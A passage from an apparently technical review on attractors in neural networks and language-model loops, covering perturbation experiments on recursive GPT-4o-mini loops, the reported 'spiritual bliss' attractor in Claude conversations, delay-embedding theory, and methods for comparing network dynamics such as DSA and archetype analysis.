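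The cycle also depends on the program around the model. The program always feeds back the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness. Choosing a less probable candidate weakened the cycle. Since the cycle persists when different models alternate, it probably comes from something they share, such as a tendency to produce the same common phrases, rather than from the weights of any one network.

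### How much text it takes to redirect a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured what happens after a single disturbance of known size. He ran GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops and inserted a passage partway through. The program updated the context in one of three modes. Append mode added each output to the end of the context, replace mode made the output the whole context, and dialog mode added each output as a turn by one of two speakers. In the standard set-up, the program kept only the last 12,000 characters of the context.

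To locate each run, a separate model converted the last 4,000 characters of its context into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 12 groups. Pairs of undisturbed runs with the same starting text ended in different groups 34.7 per cent of the time. The results below are for append mode, with 200 runs at each dose. The inserted text came from the late steps of other runs of the same kind, so it read like a plausible continuation.

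| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different group from the control (%) | Excess over the random floor (points) | Changed group at once and stayed there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 62.0 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| 400 | 67.0 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

With 400 inserted tokens, the share of redirected runs was only 32 percentage points above the random floor, and only 16 per cent of runs moved to a new group and were still there at the end. Without the random floor, one could conclude that about 40 to 50 tokens are enough to redirect half of all runs. Off-topic paragraphs had little effect at any length, so the content of the inserted text mattered as well as its length.

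At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed group when the program inserted the text. Of these, 32 ended in the new group, 24 ended in some other group, and 13 recovered in the sense that they returned to their original group. By these counts, 28 per cent of all runs changed group immediately and ended outside their original group, although Kaplanski gives about 36 per cent for this measure.

The rate of lasting escape also depends on the grouping method. At 400 tokens, it was 10 per cent with four groups and 39.5 per cent with an algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically. The analysis sets the boundaries between groups, so they need not match the boundaries of any basin.

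#### What the program remembers

In the standard set-up, the inserted text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski kept the full context instead, more runs escaped their original group. With about 400 tokens of inserted text, half of the runs changed group immediately and ended outside their original group. That share rose with longer insertions and levelled off at 75 to 80 per cent by 1,500 tokens.

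The share of runs that stayed in the specific group they first moved to was 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens, 32 per cent at 2,000 and 41 per cent at 3,000. The dip was largely an effect of timing. Just after a large insertion, the last 4,000 characters are mostly inserted text, so the "new group" describes that text rather than what the model writes next. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the figures became 53, 46 and 46 per cent.

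Keeping the full history also turns a one-time perturbation into a persistent one, because the inserted passage stays in the context and the model processes it at every later step. A lasting escape could therefore mean that the loop crossed into another basin, or that the model is still responding to the inserted text. Deleting the passage after a few steps and letting the loop continue would distinguish between these explanations.

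In replace mode, almost any insertion appeared to redirect the loop, because the inserted text became the next state. Kaplanski therefore showed the passage to the model for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. The share of runs that ended in a different group fell to between 12 and 32 per cent, so most of the apparent fragility had come from the program overwriting the context.

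### A pattern seen only in transcripts

The best-known use of the word "attractor" for a language model concerns conversations between two copies of Claude. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, has a section on a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, Anthropic says the conversations drifted toward consciousness, existential questions and mystical themes, and calls this "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state". In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, someone who spent a night reading the transcripts recalls that nearly all of them moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to something like bliss.

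The pattern also appeared in automated tests that gave the models specific tasks or roles. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's figure that about 13 per cent of these interactions reached the state within 50 turns.

These observations come from text and include no measurements of internal states. They show that many conversations end up on similar themes, which is one sign of an attractor. An experimenter could test for recovery by inserting an unrelated message after the pattern has set in, then comparing how often the interrupted conversations return to the same themes with how often undisturbed conversations stay on them. Returning to the themes would be evidence of an attractor in the conversation, where the state is the transcript, but it would not identify one in the activations.

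### What text can reveal about activations

If a program keeps only the text between rounds and the texts repeat in an exact cycle, the activations also repeat, apart from rounding differences, because the model's weights are fixed. Such a cycle doesn't by itself show that the layers bring different activations closer together.

Similar texts are weaker evidence of similar activations than identical texts are. "The bridge is safe." and "The bridge is not safe." have an edit distance of only 0.17, but a model that processes their meaning correctly should represent them differently. Kaplanski's text vectors are also indirect evidence because they come from a separate model, and he says his groups are not proof of attractors inside GPT-4o-mini.

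When the text returns to normal after an internal disturbance, the layers may have shrunk the disturbance, or it may have been too small to change a token. When the text stays different, the disturbance may persist in the activations, or the model may simply be continuing from different words. An experimenter with access to the activations can separate these effects:

1. Disturb an activation, then make the model continue with the tokens of the undisturbed run. Any difference that remains in later activations comes from the disturbance itself, which earlier positions can pass on through attention.
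2. Leave the activations alone, but make the model continue from the tokens of the disturbed run. Any difference now comes from the changed text.

Doing the second run with Akarlar's prompts would show how often the model completes a wrong answer when given only its first few words. If those words led to wrong answers as often as the swapped activations did, they would be enough to explain why the model stays with a wrong answer, without assuming a basin in its activations.

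## Rebuilding and comparing attractors from recorded activity

Experimenters often record only part of a system's state, such as a few hundred neurons in a brain or the vector at one token position in a transformer. Under certain conditions, the history of a single quantity is enough to rebuild a distorted copy of the attractor, which keeps the original's loops and Lyapunov exponents but not its size or curvature. Similar distortions make it hard to compare the attractors of two networks, even when their full states are available.

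### Rebuilding a state from one measurement

The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, has a state of three numbers that change at these rates:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The Lorenz system's attractor looks like a butterfly, and the state circles one wing for a while before it switches to the other. Suppose a recording contains only x. Two successive readings give an estimate of dx/dt, and the system's first equation, dx/dt = 10(y − x), then gives y = x + (dx/dt)/10. A third reading gives an estimate of dy/dt, and the second equation, dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, then gives z = 28 − (dy/dt + y)/x. For example, if x is 5 and rising at a rate of 30, then y is 8. If y is rising at a rate of 32, then z is 20.

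Delay embedding uses the same information but doesn't require the equations. It combines n readings into a vector (x(t), x(t−τ), x(t−2τ), …), where τ is the delay between readings. The vectors are a faithful copy of the original states if the map from states to vectors is an embedding, meaning that different states always give different vectors and the map is smooth in both directions.

Floris Takens published the central theorem in 1981. O’Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Smooth embeddings in contracting recurrent networks driven by regular dynamics*, list its conditions:

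- The states form a smooth, bounded surface of m dimensions with no edges.
- The update rule is smooth, can run backward and stays the same at every step.
- The system has finitely many periodic orbits, and the Jacobian for one full circuit of each orbit has distinct eigenvalues.
- Each vector contains at least 2m + 1 readings.

The delay vectors then form an embedding for a generic (roughly, almost any) smooth measurement. Measuring only z in the Lorenz system is an exception. The system's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so the states (5, 8, 20) and (−5, −8, 20) produce identical values of z forever. A recording of z alone would therefore merge the two wings, however many readings one used.

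The number 2m + 1 comes from the need to avoid crossings. A loop drawn in a plane may cross itself like a figure eight, and a small change to the drawing only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a small change separates the two strands. A one-dimensional loop therefore needs three readings for a general guarantee, though two may be enough for a particular loop.

Many chaotic attractors are fractals rather than smooth surfaces, and Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended the result to such sets in 1991. They showed that if a set has box-counting dimension d, more than 2d readings are enough to give different states different vectors for almost every smooth measurement. The box-counting dimension measures how the number of small boxes needed to cover the set grows as the boxes shrink. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) give the Lorenz attractor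 a fractal dimension of about 2.06, calculated from its Lyapunov exponents. If its box-counting dimension is about the same, five readings are enough.

### Choosing the delay and the number of readings

These theorems assume that the readings contain no noise. In the Lorenz example, suppose each reading of x has a random error with a variance of 0.1. With readings 0.01 time units apart, the typical error is 4.7 in the estimate of y and more than 150 in the estimate of z, although z only ranges up to about 50. A delay of 0.1 reduces the error that noise causes in y to 0.7, but the system moves further between readings, so their difference is a poorer estimate of the rate of change. A common compromise is the delay at which successive readings are only weakly related, judged by their correlation or mutual information.

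The method of false nearest neighbours helps choose the number of readings. Suppose a point moves round a circle and we record only the cosine of its angle. The angles 60° and −60° both give 0.5, so the two states look identical. A reading from a quarter turn earlier is 0.87 for the first and −0.87 for the second, which shows they were false neighbours. The method counts such cases each time it adds a reading, and stops when almost none are left.

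For the circle, two readings a quarter turn apart are enough. With a delay of half a turn, the second reading is always the negative of the first, so the false neighbours remain. Noise can also separate true neighbours, so the count of false neighbours may never reach zero. Using many more readings than necessary folds the attractor into extra dimensions, which makes prediction harder.

### Measuring dimension and topology

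Grassberger and Procaccia introduced the correlation dimension in 1983. The dimension is the slope of ln C(r) against ln r at small r, where C(r) is the fraction of pairs of points closer than r. Doubling r doubles the number of close pairs on a line and quadruples it on a surface, so if C(r) rises from 1 to 4 per cent when r doubles, the estimated dimension is 2. The count should leave out pairs that are close only because one point was recorded just after the other.

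The participation ratio is easier to compute. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, and variances of 4 and 1 give about 1.5. The ratio measures how many straight directions the data spread along, which can differ from the dimension of the set they lie on.

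Persistent homology counts pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. It places a ball around every data point, enlarges all the balls together, and records when each hole appears and closes. For twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the balls join into a ring when their radius reaches 0.26, and the hole closes when their radius reaches 1. Accidental gaps in a cloud of points usually close soon after they appear, so long-lived holes are better evidence of real structure.

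| Evenly sampled shape | Dimension | Participation ratio | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus made from two equal circles | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The best-known success comes from grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a regular pattern of places. Models of continuous attractors predict that the joint activity of these cells lies on a torus. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found the torus with persistent homology. The torus persisted during sleep, when the rats were not moving through their surroundings, so the layout of the room could not have imposed it. The result fits two of Khona and Fiete's signs of an attractor,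 a low-dimensional set of states and persistence without the usual input. Topology alone cannot establish the remaining sign, a return to the torus after a disturbance.

### Why a few dozen layers are too few

A model with 32 layers gives 33 points for each token position, one before the first layer and one after each layer. These form 528 pairs, so the smallest nonzero value of C(r), the fraction of pairs that are close, is 1/528. Over a tenfold range of distances, the slope therefore cannot exceed log₁₀(528), or about 2.7, whatever the true dimension. Measuring a dimension of 5 over that range requires at least about 450 points, and a dimension of 10 requires about 140,000. In practice, many more are needed, because a single close pair gives a very poor estimate.

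Even with enough layers, the points would come from a single pass through the model, while dimension estimates for attractors rely on trajectories that return many times to the same neighbourhoods. Running more prompts adds points at each layer, but those points show how the prompts' activations are spread there.

A random walk can also produce low-dimensional activity. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length in an independent random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The resulting path of 33 points has no attractor, yet its participation ratio is about 2.5, and its first two principal components account for 76 per cent of the variance. A plot of those two components would show a smooth curve. The residual stream is also a running sum of layer outputs, so a similar curve from a real model is weak evidence of structure.

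Surrogate data provide a fair comparison. They are artificial recordings that keep the ordinary features of the data and destroy the structure in question:

1. Choose a measure, such as the correlation dimension or the lifetime of the longest-lived loop.
2. Generate many surrogates. For a transformer's layers, one could keep the length of each layer's contribution and randomise its direction.
3. Apply the same measure, with the same settings, to the real data and to every surrogate.
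4. Count how many surrogates give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

If none of 99 surrogates gives a result as extreme as the real data, the p-value is 0.01. For long recordings, a common method splits the signal into sine waves, shifts each one by a random amount and adds them back together. This preserves the strength of each frequency, so the test can show whether an apparently low dimension comes only from slow, correlated noise. One could apply the same test to the token-level dimension estimates in the previous section. Rejecting one kind of surrogate does not establish an attractor, because the data may differ from that surrogate in some other way.

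### Networks that embed the system driving them

The full state of an artificial network is available at every step, so there is rarely a need to reconstruct it from a single unit. Delay embedding can help when only some of the units were recorded. But the basic theorem behind it applies only when the update rule stays the same at every step, so it does not cover the successive layers of a standard transformer.

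Delay embedding is also a theory of how a network might represent an outside system that it observes only in part. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete trained small networks to predict the next value of x in the Lorenz system from its noisy history. Some had a single transformer layer. Others had a linear recurrent unit, a type of state-space model that multiplies its hidden vector by a fixed matrix at each step and adds the input. They trained about 25 networks of each type at each of four widths, from 10 to 100, and tested the layer's output in three ways:

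- **Hidden variables.** They trained decoders to recover y and z, which the network had never received.
- **Neighbours.** They counted how many of a Lorenz state's 20 nearest neighbours were also among its 20 nearest in the network's output.
- **Predictability.** They measured how much future values varied among moments that the network represented alike.

The recurrent units did better on every measure before training, and the transformers gradually approached them during training. The recurrent units also predicted slightly more accurately but were more sensitive to noise. Across networks, the quality of nonlinear decoding correlated with the quality of prediction (r = 0.76). O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella cite this figure as an R², but the corresponding R² is about 0.58.

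The attractor in this experiment belongs to the Lorenz system. While a network receives the signal, it can trace a copy of that attractor even if it has no attractor of that shape itself. For example, a unit that follows h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t) decays to zero without input. With input, its value at step t is u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + 0.25u(t−3) + …, a weighted sum of recent inputs.

One way to test whether a network has learned an attractor is to cut the outside signal and feed the network's own predictions back in. *Reservoir Computing With Dynamical Systems* (2021) applies this test to an echo state network, whose internal weights stay random while training adjusts only the output. Persistent homology showed two long-lived loops in each of the Lorenz attractor, the driven network and the network running on its own predictions.

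#### When a driven network must form an embedding

O’Reilly-Shah and Selvitella bring together existing theorems on networks that contract for every input, with each step multiplying distances by at most ρ. Such a network comes to depend only on the history of its input. Its states generically form an embedding of the driving system if two further conditions hold:

- The network has more than 2d units, where d is the dimension of the driving system.
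- The product of ρ and the largest factor by which one backward step of the driving system stretches distances is below 1.

A steady rotation never stretches distances, so its factor is 1 and any contracting network meets the second condition. A signal with two unrelated frequencies moves on a torus, so the network needs at least five units. The synthesis covers only regular circles and tori like these. For the Lorenz system, distances in the most strongly contracted direction shrink at an average rate of about 14.6 per time unit, so a backward step of 0.01 stretches them by about 16 per cent. The network would need a ρ below 0.86, or lower where the stretching is stronger than average. Without enough contraction, the driven states may still follow the driving system, but the correspondence may not be smooth.

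The condition for an embedding is simpler in linear recurrent networks. According to *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (Ng and Kutz, 2026), a matrix connects the delay vectors of the input with those of the network's states. This matrix must have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others.

Trained networks seem to form embeddings in some cases that this theory does not cover. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella cite an experiment by Uribarri and Mindlin, who trained LSTMs on one variable of the chaotic Rössler system. In 94 per cent of the successfully trained networks, the periodic orbits were linked as in the original system, and those whose orbits were linked differently predicted less accurately.

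The connection with prediction arises partly because accurate prediction requires a network to separate outside states with clearly different futures. If the network predicts a series of future readings to within ε from every outside state, any two states that it represents identically must have futures within 2ε of each other. Training usually minimises the average error, however, so the network may still merge rare states.

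### Models that must reproduce the long run

Dynamical systems reconstruction fits a model, often a recurrent network, to recorded activity. The fitted model must then reproduce the recorded system's long-run behaviour when run on its own. Durstewitz, Koppe and Thurm (2023) review this approach in *Reconstructing computational system dynamics from neural data with recurrent neural networks*.

A model can predict the next reading accurately without reproducing the attractor. When readings are taken close together, a model that repeats the last value makes only small errors, but it stays at one value forever when it runs on its own predictions. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete therefore divided each network's error by the error of this trivial model.

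Comparing long predictions point by point is too strict for a chaotic system. The largest Lyapunov exponent of the Lorenz system is about 0.9 per time unit, so an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in less than eight time units. Even a perfect model would fail after that if its starting state were slightly wrong. Reconstructions therefore need scores that ignore exact timing:

- **Where the states go.** One divides the state space into boxes and compares how often the model and the recorded system visit each one, for example with the KL divergence. If the real system spends half its time in each wing of the butterfly and the model spends 90 per cent in one, the divergence is 0.51.
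- **How they move.** A model could visit the right boxes in the wrong order, so one also compares how much of the motion occurs at each frequency.
- **How small differences change.** The model's Lyapunov exponents should match those of the recorded system, if these are available.

A large network has more exponents than the system it models, so researchers must choose which ones to compare. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also computed the exponents within the inertial manifold, the lower-dimensional surface that the network's state settles onto.

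These scores describe the region that the recordings cover. Suppose a system moves round a circle at constant speed, and its distance r from the centre changes at the rate −r(r − 1). A small disturbance away from r = 1 shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in one time unit. If r changes five times as fast, the disturbance shrinks to 0.7 per cent, but recordings made exactly on the circle look the same. Measuring how quickly a system recovers requires recordings that start away from the attractor or contain enough noise to push the system off it.

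The number of attractors can also remain uncertain. If someone recorded the one-unit network tanh(2x) only near 0.957, a model with no attractor at −0.957 could fit the data perfectly. Similarly, Eisenmann and colleagues used a network fitted to a cortical neuron. Its basin boundary is an exact property of the model, but it describes the neuron only as well as the recordings constrain the model near that boundary. For an artificial network, the original update rule is available, so one can check each predicted attractor by running the network itself.

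### What depends on the coordinates

Two networks can carry out the same process with different numbers. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, express this as a relabelling h that matches each state of one system to a state of the other. If running the first system for a step and then relabelling always gives the same result as relabelling and then running the second, the systems are conjugate:

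h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Here f and g are the two update rules. A quantity is a property of the process, not of the choice of coordinates, if every allowed relabelling h preserves it. Which quantities are preserved depends on how smooth h must be.

| Quantity | Preserved? | Condition on the relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attractors, loops and cavities | yes | continuous in both directions |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | yes | smooth in both directions |
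| Lyapunov exponents | yes | smooth, with limited stretching in both directions |
| Growth over a fixed number of steps | generally no | a rotation preserves it |
| Distance, curvature and basin width | generally no | a rotation preserves them |

Relabelling a system's states preserves the eigenvalues at a fixed point if the relabelling h and its inverse are both smooth. The Jacobian J at the fixed point becomes HJH⁻¹, where H is the Jacobian of h at that point, and this matrix has the same eigenvalues as J. A relabelling that is only continuous in both directions can change the eigenvalues. For example, relabelling each state x as x³ turns the rule x → x/2 into x → x/8, so the slope at the fixed point changes from 0.5 to 0.125. This relabelling is continuous in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero.

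A smooth change of coordinates can change the measured growth of a disturbance by a constant factor, but the effect on a Lyapunov exponent shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. A factor of 10 changes the exponent by 0.0023 per step over 1,000 steps, but by 0.07 per layer over 32 layers. Finite-time exponents of transformers can therefore depend noticeably on the coordinates.

Whether a disturbance grows or shrinks at first can even depend on the units used to measure activity. In the earlier two-unit example, a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 4b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5b(t), a disturbance of 1 in b grew to about 4 in one step. If we measure a in units eight times as large, the first equation becomes a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.5b(t), and the same disturbance shrinks to 0.71 in one step. The eigenvalues are 0.5 in both cases.

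Basin width changes in a similar way. In the one-unit network tanh(2x), each attractor is 0.957 from the boundary at zero. If we record eˣ instead of x, the distances become 1.60 and 0.62, so one basin appears much wider than the other. Basin stability also changes if the experimenter draws disturbances uniformly in the new coordinates, because that draw is not uniform in the old ones.

Distances within one network can be useful if they are measured in a meaningful unit, such as the typical distance between activations from different prompts. Delay embedding does not preserve distances, so it can recover an attractor's topology and Lyapunov exponents but not its original width. If the delay vector has more entries than the original state, it also produces extra exponents that do not belong to the system, which one has to identify and discard.

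### Dynamical similarity analysis

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen et al., 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a method for comparing how two networks change over time. It relies on the fact that a nonlinear rule can become linear when we track more quantities. For example, the rule a(t+1) = 0.5a(t), b(t+1) = 0.9b(t) + a(t)² is nonlinear. If we also track c = a², it becomes linear, because c(t+1) = 0.25c(t) and b(t+1) = 0.9b(t) + c(t). Koopman operator theory generalises this idea, though an exact linear description may require infinitely many quantities.

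DSA uses delay vectors as an approximation:

1. Record the states of both networks at regular intervals.
2. Combine successive states into delay vectors.
3. Keep the r main directions of these vectors, scaled to equal variance.
4. For each network, fit an r-by-r matrix A that predicts the next vector from the current one.
5. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices closest together, and report the remaining difference:

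min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose A₁ multiplies two directions by 0.9 and 0.5, while A₂ multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.9. Swapping the directions makes the matrices identical, so the distance is zero. If A₂ instead multiplies both directions by 0.9, no rotation reduces the difference, and the distance is 0.4. Ostrow and colleagues often report the difference as an angle instead.

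#### Same dynamics, different shapes

For their main test, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks with 50 units each on the three-bit memory task described earlier. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed. Previous work had found that networks trained on this task have the same eight attractors despite such differences.

They compared DSA with Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of states to match another and measures the remaining difference. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, and a simple classifier could identify the architecture from them. DSA distances were close to zero, and the same kind of classifier did little better than chance on them.

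A measure that rated all systems as similar would pass this test, so Ostrow and colleagues also tested systems with different dynamics. They simulated one system with two point attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single point attractor, and adjusted the inputs so that the average trajectories were nearly the same. Procrustes analysis could not reliably distinguish the systems, while a classifier using DSA was almost perfectly accurate. The systems contained internal noise, so the data for DSA included their responses to small disturbances.

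In a third test, Ostrow and colleagues distorted a ring attractor without breaking it, and the DSA angle stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. They then gradually turned a curved line attractor into a ring. The DSA angle between the original line and the altered one remained near zero until the ring had almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2 (about 1.57).

#### What a DSA score can miss

Godara and colleagues show that DSA is not a reliable test of conjugacy in general, because its last step matches the fitted matrices only by rotation. Some relabellings stretch the state space unevenly, and no rotation of the matrices can reproduce their effect. Scaling the data to equal variance can correct a linear stretch but not a nonlinear one.

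They demonstrated this with a rule that moves every number closer to 0.5 at each step. They relabelled the states with a smooth, wavy function, which left the process the same. As they made the waves stronger, the DSA distance, adjusted for the number of dimensions, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. The distance from their own method, which considers only matches that come from relabelling the states, never exceeded about 0.08. However, they gave their method a family of relabellings that contained the right one, which nobody would have when comparing two trained networks.

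A rotation can also match systems that are not conjugate. One example uses endless sequences of symbols and a rule that shifts each sequence by one place. The shift leaves exactly two sequences unchanged when there are two symbols and three when there are three symbols, so no relabelling can match the two systems. Yet their full Koopman operators are equivalent under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation, so false matches can occur even without approximation.

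A small DSA distance is therefore a reason to look for shared dynamics, and a large one to look for differences. The conclusion is stronger in the test with 240 networks because researchers had already examined the fixed points directly. Two networks may differ in their internal dynamics or only in how inputs affect them. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of DSA that separates these effects before comparing the systems.

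### Comparing a network with ideal systems

Conjugacy can be too strict a test for a network that only needs to work for a short time. A ring attractor and a slow ring with a few stable points are not conjugate, although they can store an angle equally well for a few seconds. *Dynamical Archetype Analysis* (Ságodi and Park, 2025) instead compares behaviour over a chosen period. Its library contains five ideal systems, or archetypes: a single point attractor, a pair of point attractors, a line attractor with two ends, a ring attractor and a cycle.

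For each archetype, the method learns a smooth, reversible deformation Φ that brings the ideal trajectories as close as possible to the recorded ones. It then reports two numbers, the distance that remains between the trajectories and the complexity of the deformation:

∫ ‖∇Φ(x) − I‖ dx

Here ∇Φ is the Jacobian of the deformation and I is the identity matrix. Moving the whole system without stretching it has zero complexity, while stretching a line of length 1 by 10 per cent has a complexity of 0.1. A good match needs both a small remaining distance and a simple deformation, because a complicated enough deformation could make many different systems look alike over a short period.

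Ságodi and Park tested the method on a ring altered in two ways. When they bent the ring smoothly, the method largely recovered the deformation until the bending became too large. When they added a small random velocity, the exact ring of fixed points broke immediately, but the mismatch grew slowly, in line with the slow loss of memory. The method also matched three standard oscillators to the cycle, and it matched a recurrent network trained to track an angle to the ring. DSA did not clearly match the approximate rings to the ideal ring, or the oscillators to the ideal cycle.

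In these results, "ring" describes behaviour over the measured period, not the final state. The method also needs much more computation than DSA, and so far Ságodi and Park have applied it only to systems without time-varying input.

The closest archetype may still be a poor description. Ságodi and Park tested a system with two separate line attractors, which is not in the library, and its closest match was the pair of point attractors. That match captures the choice between two alternatives but misses the continuous quantity that each line can store. A large remaining distance can indicate that the library lacks a suitable archetype, or that the method's deformations were not flexible enough.
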